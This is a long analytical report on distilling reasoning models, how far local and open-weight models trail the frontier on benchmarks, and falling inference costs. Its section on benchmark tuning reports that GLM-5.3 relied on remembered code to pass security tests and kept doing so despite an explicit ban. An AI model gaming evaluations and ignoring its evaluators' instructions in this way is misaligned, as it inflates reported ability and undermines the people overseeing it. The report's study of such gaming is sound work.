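| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The active-parameter column understates the size gap between R1 and its students, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model and a machine has to store all its parameters, not only the active ones. The 14B student, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card when quantized to four bits, kept most of R1's ability in mathematics. Even the 1.5B student solved more than twice as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. The students did worse in science, and the smallest scored not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA's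 four-option questions.

### Could the small model have learned on its own?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also compares distillation with training a small model directly by reinforcement learning, with no teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the distilled version of the same model scored 72.6%. The distilled version also led by 7 points on GPQA and 3 on MATH.

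One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reward. If a small model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it gets almost nothing to learn from, whereas a teacher's trace contains a full solution. Very few traces may be enough. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes training the same 32B model on R1's solutions to fewer than 1,000 old AIME problems. The solutions were unfiltered, and about 15% were wrong. The resulting model still beat the best models that other groups had made from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone, including DAPO-32B. It also wrote much longer answers, so some of its advantage depended on using more inference compute.

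Other comparisons show a smaller advantage for distillation, or favor reinforcement learning. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), Mistral tried both approaches on a 24B model and got an average of 60.7 with distillation and 58.9 with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average of 93.6% for DAPO-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and 91.4% for a version of Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1. That average covers three mathematics tests on which both models scored above 90%, so it is weak evidence about hard problems, where DeepSeek found its largest gap. A different reinforcement learning recipe reached only 85.1% with the same base model, possibly because its training problems were too easy.

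Recent base models may also have learned some reasoning from traces posted online, in which case reinforcement learning on them doesn't entirely do without a teacher. DeepSeek checked this with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it also developed more advanced reasoning strategies. A small model can therefore learn to reason without copying a stronger one, although copying has usually taken less compute and has often worked better.

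### What small students miss

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that a stronger teacher isn't always better for a small student. The study tested Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It compared teachers that write long chains of thought with teachers that write short ones, and large teachers with small ones, such as Qwen2.5's 72B and 3B versions. The R1 scores partly fit this finding, since the smallest student lost far more performance than the others, but it still learned a good deal.

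Distillation seems to pass on facts less well than methods. Epoch AI estimates that distillation from R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA, but by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. It also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes are distilled, often do worse at recalling knowledge. If a small model lacks a fact, thinking longer may not help. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) examines whether small models fail because they lack facts or because they don't notice when their reasoning has gone wrong. To separate the two, the study used problems that each model solved in between a quarter and three quarters of 16 attempts, so that every problem was within its reach but not easy. Missing facts would be easier for home users to fix, because a local model can look things up.

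Distilled models may also be brittle, doing well on familiar kinds of test and worse elsewhere. Epoch AI lists this as a risk because a developer can choose traces that suit particular benchmarks. There is little direct evidence on unfamiliar tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. The gap between open-weight and closed models was almost twice as large on the private benchmarks. Heavy training of open-weight models on benchmark-like traces could explain this, but so could tuning them to public tests without distillation. According to the analysis, some private testers may also have used degraded versions of the open models served by hosting companies, which would exaggerate the difference.

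Epoch AI guesses from broader evidence that distillation makes training several times more efficient. The Olmo 3 model, whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. People comparing answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch would still be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

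### If developers hide their reasoning

Distillation requires a teacher model, and the companies with the best ones don't want rivals to copy them. OpenAI has shown only summaries of its models' chains of thought since o1. Google has complained that competitors bombard Gemini with questions designed to bring out its reasoning, and one allegedly sent more than 100,000 prompts, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic has accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs.

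Such copying is hard to stop because it takes so little text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, or about 5,000 for each of the 800,000 samples. Generating them would cost about $4,400 at the $1.10 per million tokens that Erdil calculated for DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 is built on, and under $100,000 even at twenty times that price. Sending 100,000 prompts also wouldn't stand out much. PrismML estimates that an agent makes hundreds of model calls per job, so an honest customer could send that many in a few hundred jobs.

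Developers might instead alter their models' text so that student models learn less from it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* argues that such defenses fail once the student is trained with some reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI makes the best case that access to the leaders' models matters. A laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on text generated by their models. The leaders can also invent and copy, and they have more compute for experiments. Only training on a stronger model's text mainly helps laboratories that are behind. Epoch thinks it reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it. If the leaders kept their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers, their rivals would lose most of that help.

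Others expect the gap to close anyway. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and reproduce it. On this view, distillation speeds up the cycle but is only one of the ways that secrets get out. The case of o1 gives this view some support. DeepSeek released an open-weight model with similar reported scores about four months after o1, although o1's users had seen only summaries of its reasoning. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, with reasoning chains still mostly hidden. But the leaders' final answers were on sale all that time, so this record can't show what would happen if they withdrew the models altogether. Copied text also has limits as a source of skill. Epoch, following the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, thinks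 that reasoning well in many settings takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which trailing laboratories will have to do themselves.

When companies hide their models' chains of thought, small local models are less exposed than large open-weight ones, because developers of small models don't need a closed teacher. Anyone can run a large open-weight model on rented chips, read its whole chain of thought and train a 27B model on it, and no company can cut off that access later. Hiding chains of thought can therefore hold back local models only indirectly, by holding back the large open-weight models that teach them. Local users would lose more if companies stopped publishing weights, because they would get no new base models to train and no new teachers whose reasoning they could read in full. In April 2026 Epoch saw signs that Alibaba, whose Qwen models were the starting point for Bonsai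 and for most of the models distilled from R1, was moving further toward closed releases.

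## Benchmark records of how far local models trail the frontier

Compression and distillation can put a good reasoning model on a home machine, but only after someone has built a stronger model for it to learn from. On benchmarks, models that fit on a gaming graphics card have trailed the frontier by roughly six to twelve months. Estimates for the largest open-weight models range from two to eight months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the lag is estimated.

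### How to compute a lag

Suppose that a local model released on date D scores S on some benchmark, and that T is the earliest date on which any frontier model scored at least S. Then

lag = D − T

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on a gaming graphics card when quantized to 4 bits, came out on July 15, 2025 and scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. In Epoch AI's data, the first frontier model to do at least as well was the full version of o1, which came out on December 5, 2024 and scored 75%. The lag is 222 days, or 7.3 months.

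A small change in the score can change the lag by months. If EXAONE had scored two points higher, it would have beaten o1 and been matched with o3-mini, from January 2025, which would make the lag 5.5 months.

The measured lag depends even more on the choice of benchmark. Google's Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, scored 43% on GPQA Diamond, a level Claude 3 Opus had passed 12.4 months earlier. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the first model to reach Gemma's rating was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released 4.6 months before Gemma.

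Another method is to fix a threshold and see when each side first crosses it. Here are the results for GPQA Diamond in the same data, counting models with up to 40 billion parameters as local:

| Threshold | First frontier model | First local model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | GPT-4 Preview, November 2023 | Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 | 10.4 |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 5.3 |
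| 60% | o1-mini, September 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| 70% | o1, December 2024 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | 7.3 |
| 80% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | none by August 2025 | more than 4 |

The data leave out o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. If it also passed 70%, the lag in the 70% row is ten months. Setting the hardware limit at 28 billion parameters lengthens the lag in the 60% row from 4.3 months to 6.2, because the first local model within that limit to reach 60% came out in March 2025.

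### What fits on one gaming card

These data come from *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, an August 2025 study by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. The study includes only models that fit entirely in the memory of a single gaming graphics card.

The study allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, typical of 4-bit files, plus 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token context and 2 GiB for software. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.) An RTX 4090, with 22.4 GiB of memory, can then hold about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090, with 29.8 GiB, about 40 billion. The study used limits of 28 and 40 billion. At the time, a 5090 cost less than $2,500.

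Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, far more than 8,000, and estimates that the cache would then take 15 GiB. That would lower the 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters and rule out EXAONE 4.0 32B. But the cache estimate looks too high for many current models. Qwen3-32B would need only about 2.5 GB for 20,000 tokens at the 8-bit precision Epoch assumed, based on figures from Sadhukhan and colleagues, so a model like that still fits easily.

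Somala and Emberson then fitted a straight line to each group's best scores over time and measured the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | hard science questions | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 |
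| LM Arena | which answers people prefer | 12.4 |

The top three rows overlap because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests. So the study effectively has two findings: local models trail by about seven months on exam-style questions and by about a year on people's preferences. On LM Arena, though, local models were improving faster, by 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

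The local and frontier models had unequal inference budgets. The scores came from several testers, including the developers, and each tester chose the reasoning settings for its own runs.

### Local models in 2026

Engadget reports that in Artificial Analysis' April 2026 rankings, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the lag was at most about eight months if GPT-5 was the first model to reach 42, and possibly longer if another model reached it earlier. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, and the leading cloud models scored 57.

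Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B on April 22. It scored 46, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, so a gaming card could run it too.

The article tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro available at the time. That laptop had 128 GB of memory throughout the period. To qualify, a model had to fit in that memory and generate at least five tokens a second.

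| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The March 2025 entry does not follow the article's own rule, because Qwen2.5 72B was still available and scored higher. Much of the later progress came from mixture-of-experts models. The laptop could generate only 8 to 12 tokens a second with a dense 70B model, but 40 to 60 with gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but it fits because the developer antirez stored most of its experts at about two bits per parameter and the more sensitive layers at eight, in an 81 GB file.

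The laptop's extra memory made little difference to scores in May 2026. In Artificial Analysis's tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored one point more than Qwen3.6 27B, which needs less than a fifth of the memory. Those tests use hosted models at full precision, and compression may erase the lead. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that a 4-bit copy of a dense model loses one to three points and that the compressed V4 Flash loses slightly more.

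The article also describes the rise from 10 to 47 as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, and projects a score of about 75 by May 2027. But a score of 20 on the index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10, so there is no good reason to expect the scores to keep doubling. The more solid finding is that a laptop with the same amount of memory went from running a very weak model to running one 10 or 11 points below the leaders of April 2026.

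Five tokens a second is also a low bar for a reasoning model, because a 20,000-token answer takes over an hour at that speed. Qwen3.6 27B should run much faster on the newest MacBook, which has a memory bandwidth of 614 GB per second. Dividing that bandwidth by 15 GB and taking off 30% gives about 29 tokens a second, or 12 minutes for the same answer, though generation slows as the text gets longer.

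These scores are probably no longer the record. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8-27B, the model that Wang and colleagues organized into teams of agents.

### Open-weight models of any size

Most published lags are for the best open-weight model on any hardware, including the four-month average that Epoch AI reported in May 2026. That average uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model.

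This test favors the open-weight models. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would have been six months.

Results for narrower skills are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index in October, when the best open-weight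 model was GLM-5.3, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

None of these figures measures how far local models trail the frontier, because the models behind them are far too large for most local machines. GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) and Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion) need the largest workstations, and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) is too large even for those.

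Epoch AI's data include Alibaba's hosted version of a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a 32 GB card at 4 bits. The model dates from February 25, 2026, and scores 144.9 on the ECI. The frontier first passed that level with o3 in April 2025, so this model trailed by about ten months, compared with six for the best open-weight models of any size under a similar rule. Staying within a gaming card's memory therefore added about four months to the lag. This estimate is rough, since the model's score could plausibly be from 141 to 151, and it may not have been the best local model of its time. In the next generation, the dense 27B model scored three points higher than the 35B model on the Artificial Analysis index.

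### Months behind and points behind

A lag in months doesn't tell a user how much worse a local model is today. If the frontier improves by r points a year and local models trail by L months, the gap in capability at any one date is

gap = r · L / 12

Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A ten-month lag would thus mean a gap of 5 points at the slower rate and nearly 12 at the faster one. The 35B Qwen model fits the second figure, scoring 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), which Google had released six days earlier.

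The formula also gives a reason to doubt the four-month figure. Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models over the same period. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the six months under the stricter rule than to four.

A chart of Artificial Analysis index scores in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the difference between measuring the gap in months and in points. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60, nine points higher.

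The time lag matters to someone who wants help with a task that last year's frontier models could do, because they only have to wait for local models to catch up. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before others can use today's hacking abilities without safeguards. The gap in benchmark points matters more in a contest against someone with the newest model. AISI saw unusually large jumps from two closed models in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and does not claim that open-weight models will repeat them on the same schedule.

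### Is the lag shrinking?

SemiAnalysis claims that open-weight models have caught up twice as fast in each new era of language models as in the one before. For each era, it combined scores from a set of benchmarks and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model. In the table, the early-scaling catch-up time is measured from OpenAI's release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. The last column divides the catch-up time by the average time between leading releases.

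| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Months | Days between leading releases | Releases behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 51 | 2.9 |

The time open-weight models take to catch up has fallen steeply, but the leading companies also release models much more often. Open-weight models are still about as many releases behind as they were in 2024.

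The halving also depends on which models and tests one chooses. DeepSeek's original R1 matched o1's reported scores after about four months, but on SemiAnalysis' tests it fell 12 points short of the first closed reasoning model, and only the May version closed the gap. If the original R1 counts as catching up, the lag did not shrink between the reasoning and agent eras. In the agent era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis started from Opus 4.5 because most AI experts regard it as the first reliable agent. That is a fair reason, but with only three eras, one such choice can create or erase the pattern.

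Other evaluators get longer lags, even for the same models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks in five domains. Its method, inspired by item response theory, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models solve. CAISI explains that a 400-point increase on the resulting scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. That would raise a 50% chance of success to 91%.

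CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It also tested GLM-5.2, which it found comparable overall to GPT-5.2 from six months earlier, according to a summary by Tabbit (2026). Here are the lags for both models, in months:

| Method | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 | 4 |
| Longer simulated attack (AISI) | more than 7 | almost 7 |
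| Five domains (CAISI) | about 8 | about 6 |

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differ almost fourfold depending on the method, so only repeated measurements by the same group are useful for tracking the trend.

The records also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. In yaroslavvb's chart, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since dropped to between 2 and 3.5 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026, and its estimate of the gap rose from 7 points to 8. The earlier estimate covered almost three years and the later one only five months, so the rise may not mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that the lag has halved.

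The lag for large open-weight models has probably fallen since 2024, mostly because of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The evidence for a further fall since then is weak. For models that fit on a gaming card, the lags of eight and ten months measured in early 2026 are within the range Epoch found in 2025, so they show no clear trend.

All these estimates measure the lag from the date a company releases its model, which can be long after training. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Local models therefore trail the best model inside a laboratory by longer than any of these estimates.

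### Comparisons at equal budgets

The measured lag also depends on how much inference each model is allowed. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same limits, with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens at each short task and up to 100 million tokens for each run of the longer attack. When it raised the short-task limit to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before, so the lag on those tasks doesn't seem to come from too low a limit.

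The general indices don't give every model the same token budget. Epoch's index combines results from many reasoning settings, including a version of Claude Opus 4.6 allowed 120,000 tokens of thinking, and the match between Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 holds only for GPT-5's medium setting. SemiAnalysis served open-weight models with the software, hardware and settings of their release dates, which is realistic but doesn't equalize token budgets. The charts CAISI published with its summaries don't show whether its comparisons used equal budgets.

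Even equal token limits favor a local model in one respect, because they don't account for waiting time. At 29 tokens a second, a home machine would take a whole day to finish one attempt that used 2.5 million output tokens, while a data center could finish much sooner.

### Tuning to benchmarks

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than six to twelve months. Some odd scores in its data could reflect such tuning. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as the 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where the distilled model scored 74%. This mismatch could also arise because a 4B model can store fewer facts, or because the scores come from different testers. LM Arena's voters, by contrast, rated Gemma 3 27B highly despite its weak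 exam scores, which could mean that Google tuned it to please people in conversation.

Models can also score well by recalling code from memory. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, though sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. In other tests, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had explicitly banned it from doing so. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code, so this inflates scores for both open and closed models and doesn't necessarily make the lag look shorter.

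Epoch AI says that its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. If the gap for models that run on gaming cards also nearly doubled, as it did in the LessWrong comparison, those models would lag by one to two years. That is a guess, because the comparison tracked the leading open-weight models, most of which are far too large to fit on a gaming card.

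## Price records for old and new capabilities

A benchmark lag shows when a weaker model first reaches a score, but not how much computation the score takes. Prices are a rough guide to that computation, because companies charge for the tokens a model reads and writes. But a price also includes the seller's profit and reflects savings that only a busy server can make.

### Price per token and cost per answer

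The cost of a task is

cost = p · n

where p is the price per token and n is the number of tokens the model uses. The price per token is p alone. The fixed-capability cost is the lowest value of p·n among all the models that reach a score set earlier. The frontier cost is p·n for whichever model has the highest score at the time.

The price per token can fall while the cost of the best available answer rises. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for one cent. Its successor is a reasoning model that costs $5 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens to answer the same question, for ten cents.

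According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which cites Stanford's AI Index, a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Both figures compare models of equal performance, but they are prices per token rather than per answer, so they overstate the saving if the cheaper model writes more to get the same score. Epoch AI has since said that its series isn't ideal evidence on this question because it doesn't account for reasoning models.

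Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for the whole market from 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model, and usually launch a better one at a similar price. To capture this, Zhu estimated

log p = α + β·θ + δₜ

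where θ is a model's capability, β is how steeply the price rises with capability, and δₜ is the price level in month t for a model of constant capability. By this measure prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

The estimate depends heavily on the benchmarks behind θ. Zhu flagged six that might have leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them, and the estimated yearly decline shrank to about 30%. The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index, and there was no clear decline from January to July 2026.

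Zhu's 40% fall in prices is much slower than the falls PYMNTS and Epoch AI report, partly because Zhu averages over models of every quality. PYMNTS and Epoch AI track the cheapest model that is good enough, which suits someone who will switch models to save money.

### The cost of an old score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) accounted for token use as well as price. They multiplied each model's lowest price between April 2024 and November 2025, taken from archived web pages, by the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded when testing the model. They then estimated how the cost of running a benchmark at a given score changed over time. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

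| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 4.6× |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 4.7× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× | (too little data) |

They summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. The evidence on software is weak because it has 13 data points and the interval includes a possible price rise. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell much faster for high scores (31-fold a year) than for low ones (1.7-fold).

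Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate technical progress from competition by looking at open-weight models. Any hosting company can serve these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. They divided the fall in these prices by the improvement in chips and got about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Algorithms here include everything except hardware, such as better training data, distillation and more efficient serving software. They assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. If performance per dollar rises by 30% a year instead, as stated in the title of their source, algorithms account for about a 3.5-fold fall.

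In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI reported a faster fall. They found the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, again counting the tokens used. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. It fell by about 66% a quarter when a score was new and 32% two years later. Sustained for a full year, those rates would be falls of about 75-fold and 5-fold.

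Emberson and Roodman's most striking example is GPQA Diamond. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an OpenAI model from January 2025 answered 81% of the questions correctly at $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at $0.0004 each. Pplware calls the earlier model o3, but the date it gives matches the smaller o3-mini. Emberson and Roodman warn that developers may have trained models for these particular tests and that customers don't keep switching to the cheapest model. They also have only three years of data.

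Zhu tried to measure the same thing with the market-wide index and couldn't. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported a trend in the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision. Depending on the months included, the estimate is a rise of 0.31 or 0.79 a year in logs, or a fall of 0.48, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured only once, in the summer of 2026, how many tokens each model needs, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. The result therefore doesn't contradict Epoch AI's.

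### The cost of the best score

In Gundlach and colleagues' data, matching old scores got cheaper, while the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The rate is very uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models, but the direction is plausible. They give an example in which the price of inference falls tenfold but a small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, so the best result costs ten times more than before.

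The share of progress that came from spending more varied by test. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the benchmark constant, and the best score available on a small budget had almost stopped rising. On the mathematics test, a ten-cent run reached about the level a one-dollar run had reached three months earlier. Developers seem to have found ways to improve mathematical reasoning without making it much more expensive to use.

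The last few points of a benchmark score can account for most of the cost. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports the cost of running Artificial Analysis's intelligence index in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting scored 53 and cost $2,486, while the open-weight GLM-5 scored 50 and cost $547, which is 78% less.

### ARC-AGI-1, from thousands of dollars to 52 cents

ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first set of puzzles, shows how quickly an expensive result can become cheap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a test of an early version of o3 on 100 puzzles that OpenAI couldn't see in advance. With 6 samples per puzzle, the model used an average of 335,000 tokens per puzzle and scored 75.7%. With 1,024 samples, it used 57 million tokens per puzzle and scored 87.5%. Using about 170 times as many tokens raised the score by about 12 points, or a little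 over 5 points for each tenfold increase.

The dollar cost is less certain, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version and the one in the test never had a price. ARC Prize has used three prices in turn. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quotes an original cost of $6,677 for another 400 puzzles, on which the model used 111 million tokens, so the first price was about $60 per million. In 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, about $600, and later to that of o3-pro, $80. Applying each price to the token counts gives these costs per puzzle:

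| Price per million tokens | 6 samples (75.7%) | 1,024 samples (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* describes a tenfold rise in the estimated cost of the same work, from about $3,000 to perhaps $30,000. The middle row explains the rise.

In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The addendum compares this with $200 for o3-preview, a drop of about 400-fold in 11 months. At ARC Prize's current price for o3-preview, the drop was 54-fold. In February 2026 ARC Prize verified that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle, ten percentage points higher than the $4,560 run and nearly 9,000 times cheaper.

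That rate is a poor guide to how fast other costs will fall, because the starting point was unusually wasteful. OpenAI had chosen 1,024 samples to show what the model could do at almost any price. The fall from $27 to $0.49 is a better guide, since o3-preview used only six samples for the $27 result, but it is still faster than the average that Emberson and Roodman found. Developers also had more than a year to work on a famous benchmark, and OpenAI had already trained o3-preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles.

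Harder tests have replaced the old one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.96 a puzzle, compared with 31% for its predecessor. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

### Does expensive inference stay expensive?

Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI disagree about how much these falling costs matter. In his argument, Ord compares two OpenAI charts of o1's AIME score, one plotting it against inference compute and the other against the compute used for reinforcement learning.

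In Epoch AI's account of the argument, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that the score rose about half as steeply with training as with inference. If so, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 100² = 10,000 times more training. He found later comparisons, from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5, broadly consistent with this.

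Ord also argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which raise the cost of every task. If most progress comes this way, using AI will keep getting more expensive, including for people who run their own models.

Denain agrees that long outputs often make new tasks possible, and that for tasks within a model's reach, more inference tends to be more cost-effective than more reinforcement learning. He thinks Ord may underestimate the value of inference, because the charts mostly omit methods such as picking the best of many attempts. But he doubts that the cost burden will last. Ord looked at the cost of models that were the best in the world when they came out, not at how cheaply later models do the same work.

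Denain estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the tenfold rate, a complex job that costs $50,000 to run on the first AI able to do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. In his worked example from FrontierMath, the cost falls threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

He also thinks the charts are too sparse to support the figure of 10,000. They have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a better training method can change the slope. In one study he cites, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, though at much lower levels of compute. The figure does depend heavily on the slope. Using the scores above without rounding the slope to one half gives about 4,300. Doubling the training slope gives about 66, which would make training slightly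 more efficient than inference.

Ord and Denain are mostly describing different costs. Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns in the same data, where the cost of matching an old score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year while record scores got more expensive. Ord is right about people who always need the best model, and Denain is right about people who can wait, including nearly everyone who relies on a home machine.

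Denain concedes two points that matter more to local users than to data center customers. He says heavily distilled models seem more brittle, so benchmarks may exaggerate how cheap a capability has become. He also thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a strong general agent, however well its developer distills it. If a model of that size doesn't fit in a home machine's memory, hosted prices could keep falling for years without local users being able to run such an agent at home.

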